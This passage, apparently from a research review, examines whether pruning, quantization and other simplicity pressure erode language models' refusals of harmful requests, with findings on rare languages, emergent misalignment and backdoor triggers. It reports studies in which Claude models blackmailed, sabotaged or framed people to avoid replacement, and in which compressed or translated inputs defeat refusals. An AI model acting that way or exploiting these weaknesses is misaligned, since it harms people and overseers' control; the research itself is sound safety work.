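| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 68% |
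| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (27 varied reasoning tasks) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Boolean expressions (one of the 27) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The model could still use a fact given in its input, but it was worse at recalling one from memory. It largely kept its ability to reason logically. Some scores rose, although the gain on Boolean expressions was about 12 more correct answers out of 250 and could be chance.

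The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, giving the right token about 17% less probability on average. But this general damage does not explain the lost facts. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual weights to delete from a list of passages to forget. BalancedSubnet damaged general prediction slightly more, yet TriviaQA fell only to 76.6% and GSM8K to 61.0%. However, the model still recited 60% of the historical quotations, which were not on the list. Suppressing memorization broadly therefore removed more facts than suppressing chosen passages.

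Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues sorted types of fact by how often the two things each fact links appear together in training text. Accuracy on the most common types, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by only a few points. On the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, but the contrast is large. Losses of this size are not visible in the average TriviaQA score, which kept 83% of its value.

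### Why arithmetic fell with the facts

The edited model could still plan solutions to arithmetic problems but lost some of its ability to calculate precisely. The loss is surprising because a model can in principle compute sums it has never seen. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, while it stayed at about 26% on computer science questions.

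Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorized many sums outright, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for little else. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter account from their company, Goodfire, mentions earlier research that found components for adding numbers in particular ranges. Such a component would help the model calculate, but on so few tokens that its average curvature would be low. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

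If the second is right, a skill can be vulnerable because it depends on weights the model seldom uses for other text, even if the skill isn't a list of stored items. Even a compact rule for refusing harmful requests might rely on components that the model hardly uses for ordinary text. An edit based on ordinary text would then rank those components among the least important, even if the rule worked well on new requests. A developer could raise their ranking by including harmful requests and refusals in the text used to measure curvature, but this would protect refusals of unusual requests missing from that sample only if they relied on the same components.

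### Weight decay and the separation

Merullo and colleagues also trained vision transformers on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. Before their edit, the network reproduced 81.6% of the random labels. Afterward, it reproduced 3.5% and gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% because, as in modular arithmetic, the exceptions removed were errors.

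When they raised weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6, the difference in how sharp and flat directions responded to memorized and ordinary images typically grew, with a large jump at around 0.3. This suggests that, besides weakening memorization, weight decay may push what remains into directions the network uses for little else, where a later edit could remove it more cleanly. Useful exceptions would also be easier to remove. This evidence comes only from image networks trained with wrong labels, and it covers how strongly the directions responded, not the effect of deleting them.

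### No test of refusals

Neither the VaultGemma report nor the curvature study tested refusals. *vaultgemma 1b*, Google's published description of the model, states that Google released only a pretrained version, so VaultGemma had no safety training to lose. Merullo and colleagues' benchmarks in the curvature study cover knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and include no harmful requests. To fill this gap, researchers could apply the curvature study's edit to a safety-trained model and measure refusals of common and unusual harmful requests separately.

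## Refusal of harmful requests after pruning and quantization

Researchers have already measured refusals after ordinary pruning and quantization, mainly because people run compressed models on phones and laptops. If compression damages refusals before general ability, then at some level of compression a safety-trained model should refuse noticeably fewer harmful requests while its general scores stay about the same. Some compressed models do this. Others lose arithmetic long before they lose refusals, and a few refuse more than they did before compression.

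### Vision-language models

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compressed LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They pruned it with Wanda, a method that multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. They also made a 4-bit version. Another language model then sorted each version's replies to 420 harmful inputs:

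| Compression | Coherent refusals | Incoherent refusals | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% of weights pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% pruned | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit weights | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

The refusal rate was low from the start because 150 of the inputs paired a neutral question with a harmful image, which the model usually just described.

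Coherent refusals dropped sharply between 30% and 50% pruning. But compliance also fell, by about 8 points, and incoherent refusals rose by 18. The model was losing its ability to write a sensible reply, so the drop in coherent refusals is poor evidence that refusal fails before other abilities. The result at 30% is better evidence, because the model still wrote coherently and complied more often than the original model, though by only 3.4 points, or about 14 of the 420 replies.

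The 4-bit version kept far more coherent refusals than the version with half its weights pruned. It did about as well as a version with 20% to 30% pruned, although 4-bit storage takes only about a quarter of the space.

Elluru and colleagues measured general ability on a smaller model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, and compressed only the parts that handle images. Before compression, it scored 47.9%, 59.9% and 54.1% on three question-answering tests. Pruning half the weights reduced these scores to 42.0%, 52.2% and 47.5%, a relative loss of 12% to 13%. Quantization to 4 bits reduced them to 45.6%, 56.5% and 51.8%, a relative loss of 4% to 6%. In the larger model, coherent refusals fell by 44% after pruning and 13% after quantization. Compression seems to have reduced refusals more than general ability, but the two sets of figures come from different models with different parts compressed.

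### Compressed models that pass quality checks

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. One of the quality measures was BERTScore, which rates how closely a model's answers resemble reference answers. In nine versions, quality fell by less than 2 points or rose, while the refusal rate fell by more than 10 points. A tenth version narrowly missed the 2-point quality limit.

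| Model | Quantization | Change in BERTScore, points | Change in refusal rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4-bit GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4-bit AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | 4-bit GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
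| Mistral-7B | 4-bit GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round the weights. The 2-bit and 3-bit versions use formats from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. In the same family of formats, none of the 4-bit to 8-bit versions changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, based on another model's labels.

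Kadadekar concludes that a good quality score cannot justify skipping a safety test, and the table supports that. Each of the paper's 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure also had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. The table is weaker evidence that general ability survived. There is no obvious way that rounding a model's weights could make it 8 points better, so the higher BERTScore may reflect a change in wording or length.

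The collapse in Llama-3.2-1B depended on how its weights were rounded. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, quantized the same model to 4 bits with another method, NF4. They used AdvBench, the collection of harmful instructions from which Kadadekar also drew, and the refusal rate fell by only 0.4 points. They did the same with seven other models of under 2 billion parameters and measured how often each one preferred a correct answer to a false one:

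| Model | Change in refusal rate, points | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −18.5 | +9.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 | +6.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −6.2 | +0.6 |
| SmolLM2-135M | −4.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | −8.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +1.2 | +3.0 |

The first four models refused significantly less often without a significant loss of accuracy. The two Qwen models and Llama-3.2-1B lost accuracy while their refusal rates barely changed, so refusal and general ability can evidently decline separately.

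Even these comparisons depend on the scoring. When Abbas and colleagues presented the same questions to SmolLM2-1.7B with lettered options, quantization lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points instead of raising it by nearly 10. A researcher could therefore use the same model and questions to argue that general ability had held or collapsed. The refusal figures come from a keyword detector, which recorded an average drop of 4.7 points, but a reply that no longer looks like a refusal is not always useful to someone who wants to do harm. After calibrating their measurements against labels from two people, the researchers estimated that harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points.

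### Models that lose other abilities first

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that refusals don't fail first. They removed whole layers from four safety-trained models and measured six abilities before and after. Their refusal score averages the share of 100 unsafe prompts a model declined and the share of 100 harmless prompts it answered. A model that treats all prompts alike scores 50%, so the last column shows how much of the score above 50% remained.

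| Model | Layers removed | Function calls kept | Arithmetic kept | Refusal score kept, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4% | 2% | 64% |

Pruning reduced the share of unsafe prompts that the models declined from 66%–97% to 29%–51%. The pruned models could hardly do arithmetic or call a function (write a correctly formatted request to another program). Of the six abilities, only following instructions survived better than refusal on average. When Dhoka and colleagues removed a single layer from the Llama model, it kept at least 75% of its score on every ability except arithmetic, where it kept 35%.

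Part of the reason may be that refusal is easier to get right. A model can decline a request in many ways, but one wrong digit spoils a sum and one misplaced bracket spoils a function call. A ranking of which ability fails first therefore depends on how strict each test is, as well as on how the model stores the ability.

Several studies found that ordinary compression left refusals nearly intact. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, by Prasad and Pal (2026), reports that standard 4-bit quantization made little difference to safety in most models, and that the randomness used in choosing each word mattered more. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B gave safe replies to 92.9% of harmful requests in English at full precision, 93.7% after AWQ and 93.4% after GPTQ. Llama-3.1-8B's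 share fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ, a change smaller than the variation between runs. SmoothQuant reduced Gemma's share to zero, but only because it damaged the model so badly that nearly all its output was invalid.

Pruning can also make models refuse harmful requests more often. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) reports that moderate pruning with Wanda made safety-trained models more resistant to disguised harmful requests without noticeably affecting their predictions of ordinary text. The paper suggests that pruning acted as a regularizer and made the models more sensitive to unnatural wording. If so, some simplicity pressure could help models handle unusually phrased requests.

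In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), Si, Li and colleagues pruned weights that contributed to unsafe replies. Removing about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights cut its unsafe replies from 22.8% to 1.2%. The pruned model also refused 46.0% of harmless prompts, up from 22.7%, and its general score fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from greater caution in general. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that pruning of this kind raised refusal in safety-trained models and lowered it in models without such training. These methods select weights by what they contribute to, but simplicity pressure does not, so the results show only that removing weights need not reduce refusals.

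### The small-weights explanation

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that pruning might harm refusals in particular because safety training relies heavily on small weights, which magnitude pruning removes first. They argue that this kind of pruning can therefore remove refusals while leaving performance on ordinary tasks intact.

They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful prompts each. With 20% of the weights pruned, the models complied with between 2 and 14 of the prompts that they had previously refused. However, Li and colleagues did not measure any general ability, so their results can't show which failed first. They also report how many replies changed in either direction, and subtracting the lost refusals from that number gives the new ones. Adding up all six models gives these totals, out of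 600 replies:

| Compression | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 19 | 24 | +5 |
| 4-bit weights | 34 | 46 | +12 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 28 | 35 | +7 |
| 20% pruned | 44 | 40 | −4 |

Overall, the models refused about as often as before. The keyword detector counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so some of the measured increases in refusals may be harmful answers with a warning attached. But the same detector also measured the decreases, and the totals do not show the general collapse of refusals that Li and colleagues describe.

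Li and colleagues did not check whether refusals depend on small weights either. Safety training might change many weights only slightly, but those weights can themselves be large. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.050 to 0.051. Magnitude pruning would keep that weight if most others were smaller, and the change would survive. Quantization in steps of 0.01 would round both values to 0.05 and erase the change. If refusals depended mainly on small changes like this, quantization would be more likely than pruning to damage them.

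In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked models questions that could not be answered from the information given and measured how often they chose a stereotype instead of "unknown". Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, raised that share from 15% to about 33% in Phi-3.5 when half the weights were removed, while Wanda left it at 14%. In Mistral-7B, the share rose from 28% to about 41% with magnitude pruning and to 52% with Wanda. Because the more harmful method differed between the two models, the removal of small weights is unlikely to be a general explanation for how pruning affects trained restraint, though neither result concerns refusals directly.

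Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that only about 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models were critical to safety without also being important for general ability. Elluru and colleagues pruned half the weights in 30 supposedly critical components of LLaVA, which left 32.5% coherent refusals. Pruning half the weights in 30 random components left an average of 32.6%. The two findings are compatible because a small number of weights can be spread over many components, but the second suggests that refusals do not depend on a few components that pruning might damage by chance.

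### Rounding errors that push either way

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave three models 400 harmful requests, disguised in ways people have tried in practice, to find out why studies of quantization disagree. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Compliance did not change significantly in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B or an 8-bit version of the Llama model.

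The 4-bit Llama model also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Although its refusals changed the most, its general predictions hardly changed. On average, it gave the words of the original model's harmless replies about 4% less probability, compared with about 13% less for the two Qwen models.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors in the Llama model with shuffled or random errors of the same size. Across six such versions, compliance fell by an average of only 1.1 points, although individual versions moved by up to 7 points in either direction. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error raised compliance by an estimated 3.7 points. This increase was not significant on its own, but it differed clearly from the effect of the real errors. Halving the errors made the loss of general predictive ability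 almost undetectable, but compliance was still 5.8 points lower than at full precision.

Refusals therefore depended more on which way individual weights happened to move than on how much precision the model lost. This helps explain why two quantized versions of one model can behave so differently. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused about 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied 5.2 points less often. The prompts differed, but the software and rounding errors did too, so a result for one 4-bit version is weak evidence about another.

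### What an average can hide

General scores can miss large changes in behavior. When Rath and Maliakkal pruned half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 3.5% while its stereotyped answers nearly doubled. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights unchanged and compressed the intermediate results that a model stores and uses as it writes. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by 3%.

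An overall refusal rate can hide failures on rare requests. Suppose ten of a test's 10,000 harmful prompts, or 0.1%, concern one unusual danger. If a model refuses all ten before compression and none after, its refusal rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points, for example from 95.0% to 94.9%. The rate can still rise if the compressed model also refuses slightly more of the common requests. Pruned image classifiers similarly kept most of their average accuracy, while a minority of classes accounted for most of the loss.

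Testing the category separately takes many prompts. If a model fails on 1% of requests of some kind, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failures is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 prompts without a failure. If one prompt fails, the number rises to about 470. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

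If a model passes all 10 prompts in a test, we can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 26%. With 100 prompts and no failures, the rate is probably below 3%. Elluru and colleagues used 420 inputs across 38 categories of harm, an average of 11 per category. Li and colleagues and Dhoka and colleagues each used 100 prompts for all kinds of harm together. The prompts also have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of one request would be weak evidence about the rest of its category.

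None of these studies sorted its harmful requests by how often similar ones had appeared in safety training. They show that compression can change refusals without changing general scores much, but not that models stop refusing rare kinds of requests before common ones. A model that keeps 95% of its refusals could have become slightly less reliable on every kind of request, or it could have stopped refusing the rarest 5% entirely.

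### How well compression stands in for training pressure

Of these methods, Wanda is the closest to a simplicity penalty applied during training. When developers measure input strength on ordinary text, Wanda gives low scores to weights that only unusual requests need, much as training would give those weights low priority in a model with limited capacity. Removing whole layers approximates the penalty less well because it also damages parts of the model that common tasks need, as the collapse in arithmetic shows.

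Quantization is less informative about simplicity pressure than its popularity suggests. In Kaya's experiment, 4-bit rounding changed refusals, but errors of the same size with the opposite sign seem to have pushed the model the other way. If rounding had worked by destroying stored detail, both should have had a similar effect. A simplicity penalty consistently favors removing whatever takes more storage than it saves, so the near-zero average effect of random errors is not evidence that such a penalty would be harmless.

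During compression, a model also cannot learn a more compact way to represent refusal or relearn it from new examples. Dhoka and colleagues briefly retrained their models after pruning. When the training mixture included refusals of harmful prompts, the refusal score returned to between 96% and 104% of its original level in all four models, while arithmetic recovered to at most 38%. After Qwen2.5-1.5B was retrained on a mixture with no examples chosen to teach refusal, it refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% before pruning.

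Pruning without further training probably exaggerates how many common refusals a model would lose to simplicity pressure during training, since developers would keep supplying examples of those. It may understate the loss of rare refusals, because a penalty applied over thousands of steps can gradually remove behavior that the data don't reinforce. In modular arithmetic, a penalty removed every inserted exception and left the rule intact. The compression studies don't show such a clean separation. The experiments on safety training after strong weight decay don't resolve the question either, because the pressure ended before the models learned to refuse. A direct test would continue the pressure during and after safety training, then measure refusals of common and unusual requests separately.

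## Whether refusal of unusual harmful requests is learned as a rule

The compression studies don't show whether a model learns refusal as a shared rule or as a separate response to each kind of request. If it learns a rule, refusal rates for common and unusual requests should stay close as simplicity pressure increases, until the pressure is strong enough to remove the rule. If it learns separate responses, it should lose them one kind at a time, starting with those that come up least often relative to the storage they take, as small models do with facts.

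The two hypotheses also lead to different predictions for models under no added simplicity pressure. A model that has learned a rule should refuse kinds of harmful request that its safety training left out, while a model that has learned separate cases should comply. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests of this difference. A model can also learn only part of a rule, because it has to both recognize that a request is harmful and respond to that recognition by refusing.

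### Languages with little training data

Translating a request can make it rarer without changing its meaning. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three safety-trained models the same prompts in English and in machine translations into 22 other languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages each made up more than 1% of it, seven between 0.1% and 1%, and six less than 0.1%. The table gives the share of harmful requests the models refused.

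| Model | Common languages | Middle group | Rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the rare languages and about 1% in the common ones, so a general reluctance to refuse cannot explain the drop.

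Refusals fell with rarity, as the separate-cases hypothesis predicts. But the refusal rate alone does not show which of the two steps failed. To find out, Aziz and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity, h, at one middle layer as they read requests in the ten common languages. They averaged it over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction v:

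v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

harmfulness score of request x = h(x) · v

The models evidently use this direction when they refuse. When the researchers removed it from the models' internal activity, the refusal rate for harmful requests in common languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two.

The same direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far above the 50% expected by chance. However, harmful requests in rare languages had lower scores overall. Suppose harmful requests in English score around 8, harmless ones score around 2, and the model refuses above 5. If the scores in a rare language are around 4 and 0, harmful requests still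 score higher than harmless ones, but most fall below 5, so the model complies with them.

If the scores had merely shifted, a few examples should be enough to correct for it. Aziz and colleagues tested this without changing any of the models' weights:

1. Train a simple classifier to recognize harmful requests from the models' internal activity in the common languages.
2. Adjust the classifier and its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the rare language.
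3. For each new request, add the harmfulness direction to the model's activity if the classifier labels the request harmful, and remove the direction if it does not.

Refusals of harmful requests in rare languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. The next table gives the difference between the two rates in percentage points, including for a version of the classifier that had no examples from the rare language.

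| Model | Before | Classifier trained on common languages only | With 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

In Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came from information from the common languages, while Llama needed the additional examples. 64 requests are too few to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful in another language, so the models already had a general concept of harm but had not linked it to refusal in every language.

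Even with the correction, the models did not refuse about a third of the harmful requests. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labeled 68% of these as harmful, so adding the direction was not enough to make the model refuse. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of them, which suggests that Gemma recognized harm less reliably.

The separation may also exaggerate how well the models understand harm. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so a model could distinguish many of them from the harmful ones by topic. In tests on other prompt sets, the classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, where the wording is less obviously dangerous. Aziz and colleagues report that their correction did not reduce scores on a multiple-choice exam, but those scores were 23% to 35% in the rare languages, and guessing among the four options would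 give 25%. The models therefore had little general ability to lose, which makes it more striking that they could still sort harmful requests from harmless ones.

Simplicity pressure would probably not remove a concept that the model uses in every common language. But the adjustment that connects the concept to refusal in one rare language would last only if it saved enough bits to offset its storage. Suppose it takes 10 bits and raises the probability of refusal from 21% to 90%. It then saves log₂(0.90/0.21) ≈ 2.1 bits each time a harmful request in that language appears in safety training, so it is worth storing after five such requests, or after ten if the penalty doubles. These requests can all be different, whereas storing an isolated case takes repeated examples of that case, so harmful requests in one language are easier to cover than the same number of unrelated dangers.

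If the model lacks the rare fact that makes an unusual English-language request dangerous, it has no harmfulness signal to connect to a refusal, so a new threshold will not help.

### Weights shared across kinds of harm

More evidence of a general concept comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, which traced harmful answers to a very small part of each model. The researchers collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had disabled. For each weight W, they estimated how much deleting it would affect the loss on those answers:

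importance = W · (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

A negative value means that deleting the weight should make the harmful answers less likely. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative values, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

Deleting weights chosen using one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, deleting weights that helped a model write malware substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories, so overlapping prompts do not explain the result. The weights chosen for two different kinds of harm overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with those chosen for answering trivia questions.

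This shows that models handle different harms partly through shared weights, but those weights produce harmful answers rather than refusals. The weights important for refusing were largely different, and the researchers could impair either refusal or the production of harmful answers while leaving the other mostly intact. They could also impair a model's ability to produce harmful answers without destroying its ability to recognize harmful requests or explain why they were dangerous. The study is therefore good evidence for a shared concept of harm but only indirect evidence for a shared rule of refusal. Its categories, such as malware and hate speech, are also common subjects of safety training, so transfer between them is weak evidence of how a model would handle a danger that appeared once in training.

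The shared weights seem to be partly a product of safety training. Across checkpoints of one OLMo model, the ability to produce harmful answers became separable from other abilities mainly once training began to reward preferred responses over rejected ones. Before that stage, deleting the weights worked mostly by making the model refuse. If safety training can reorganize a model this way, the choice of training examples might also determine whether the model learns refusal as a rule.

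### Reasons and near-copies

Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where they acted as autonomous assistants. They could achieve a goal or avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it still took the unethical option (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

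| Training data | Approximate size, in tokens | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies that include more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of near-copies with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

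Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar situations barely helped. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model took no action itself in those conversations. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the dilemmas improved results on them but did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits.

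The reasons given in the advice seem to have mattered more than its subject. Another copy of Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misbehavior rose to 19%, although the conversations still concerned the same kinds of dilemma. The rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

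Explanations may help because of their effect on description length. Suppose a general principle takes 200 bits to store, while a narrow pattern, such as "do not threaten anyone in stories about being shut down", takes 50. If both predict the right action equally well, a preference for short descriptions favors the narrow pattern by 150 bits, no matter how many examples there are. Now suppose each example also includes an explanation of the choice, and the principle reduces the bits needed to encode that explanation by 2. The principle then makes up for its extra length after 75 examples. With 10,000 examples, it saves 20,000 bits on the explanations, so it is still preferred even if every bit of the model counts 100 times. By this reasoning, a developer who planned to apply strong simplicity pressure would have another reason to include explanations in safety training.

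A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from the examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different principles. Those documents may already teach a model most of one interpretation of the examples, so that learning that interpretation requires storing less new information.

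Even after general training, the behavior can depend on irrelevant details. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models described Claude's beliefs differently from their own. As with the rare languages, a model could have the right concept without acting on it in every setting.

The dilemmas test how an assistant itself behaves, not how it responds to a user who asks for dangerous help. Kutasov and colleagues also did not compress their models or vary weight decay. Their results show that safety training can produce something like a rule, but that thousands of correct examples may not produce one.

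### When a narrow lesson costs more than a broad one

A rule's advantage under simplicity pressure depends on how much extra complexity is needed to limit a behavior to particular circumstances. Research on emergent misalignment provides a way to measure this. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) compared models that gave bad advice only about medicine with models that had become misaligned more broadly. Training on bad medical advice usually produced broad misalignment. To keep the misalignment to medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

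For a given norm, or overall size of the change to the model, the broad version achieved a lower loss on the medical training data. It was also more stable, in that random disturbances raised its loss less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow version moved back toward broad misalignment. A likely reason is that the narrow version has to represent both the behavior and the condition for using it, which the broad version can leave out. Weight decay penalizes the squared norm, so a narrow change with 1.5 times the norm of a broad one would incur 2.25 times the penalty.

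Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found indirect support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset to see whether training could reach a different solution, and found no strong runs that were better aligned overall with a similar or lower training loss. They tried only a limited set of schedules, so a narrow solution with comparably low loss could still exist.

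*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes an experiment in which researchers deleted a small set of weights that contributed to broad misalignment, then trained the models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but they became less misaligned on other subjects than models that hadn't been pruned. Deleting weights identified with one kind of advice often also reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on another.

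However, the explanation for emergent misalignment is still disputed, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect can depend on superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A behavior that looks general may therefore depend partly on a feature the training examples happen to share.

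If the difference in storage does hold for refusals, strong simplicity pressure could make a model refuse too much as well as too little. Suppose a model has learned to decline questions about making explosives but to answer a mining engineer's questions about using them safely. The engineer's questions are an exception to the refusal rule. Dropping that exception would save storage and keep the refusal rate on harmful requests high, but it would make the model less useful to the engineer. A developer would notice this only by measuring refusals of unusual harmless requests.

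### Removing unwanted rare behavior

Losing exceptions would be an advantage if the exceptions were harmful. One kind of harmful exception that researchers can study directly is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Someone can create a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with a chosen response.

Limiting a model's capacity can keep it from learning a backdoor. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues adapted RoBERTa, a small language model, to tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Some training reviews contained meaningless trigger words and were given a label chosen by the attacker. The researchers kept RoBERTa's original weights fixed and trained a small add-on. They generated all its weights from a short list of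 numbers, so shortening the list limited what it could learn.

When Zhu and colleagues cut the list from 32 numbers to 4, the trigger's success rate fell from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. They explain that the model first learns the pattern common to most examples and picks up the trigger later. Making fewer passes over the data or lowering the learning rate usually worked too, because training ended before the model learned the trigger. These two methods did little against triggers based on sentence structure in a set of news articles, perhaps because those triggers changed the articles so much that the model learned them easily.

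Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested a penalty on the weights more directly. They trained simple image classifiers to minimize

loss on clean examples + β · loss on trigger examples + λ · penalty on the weights

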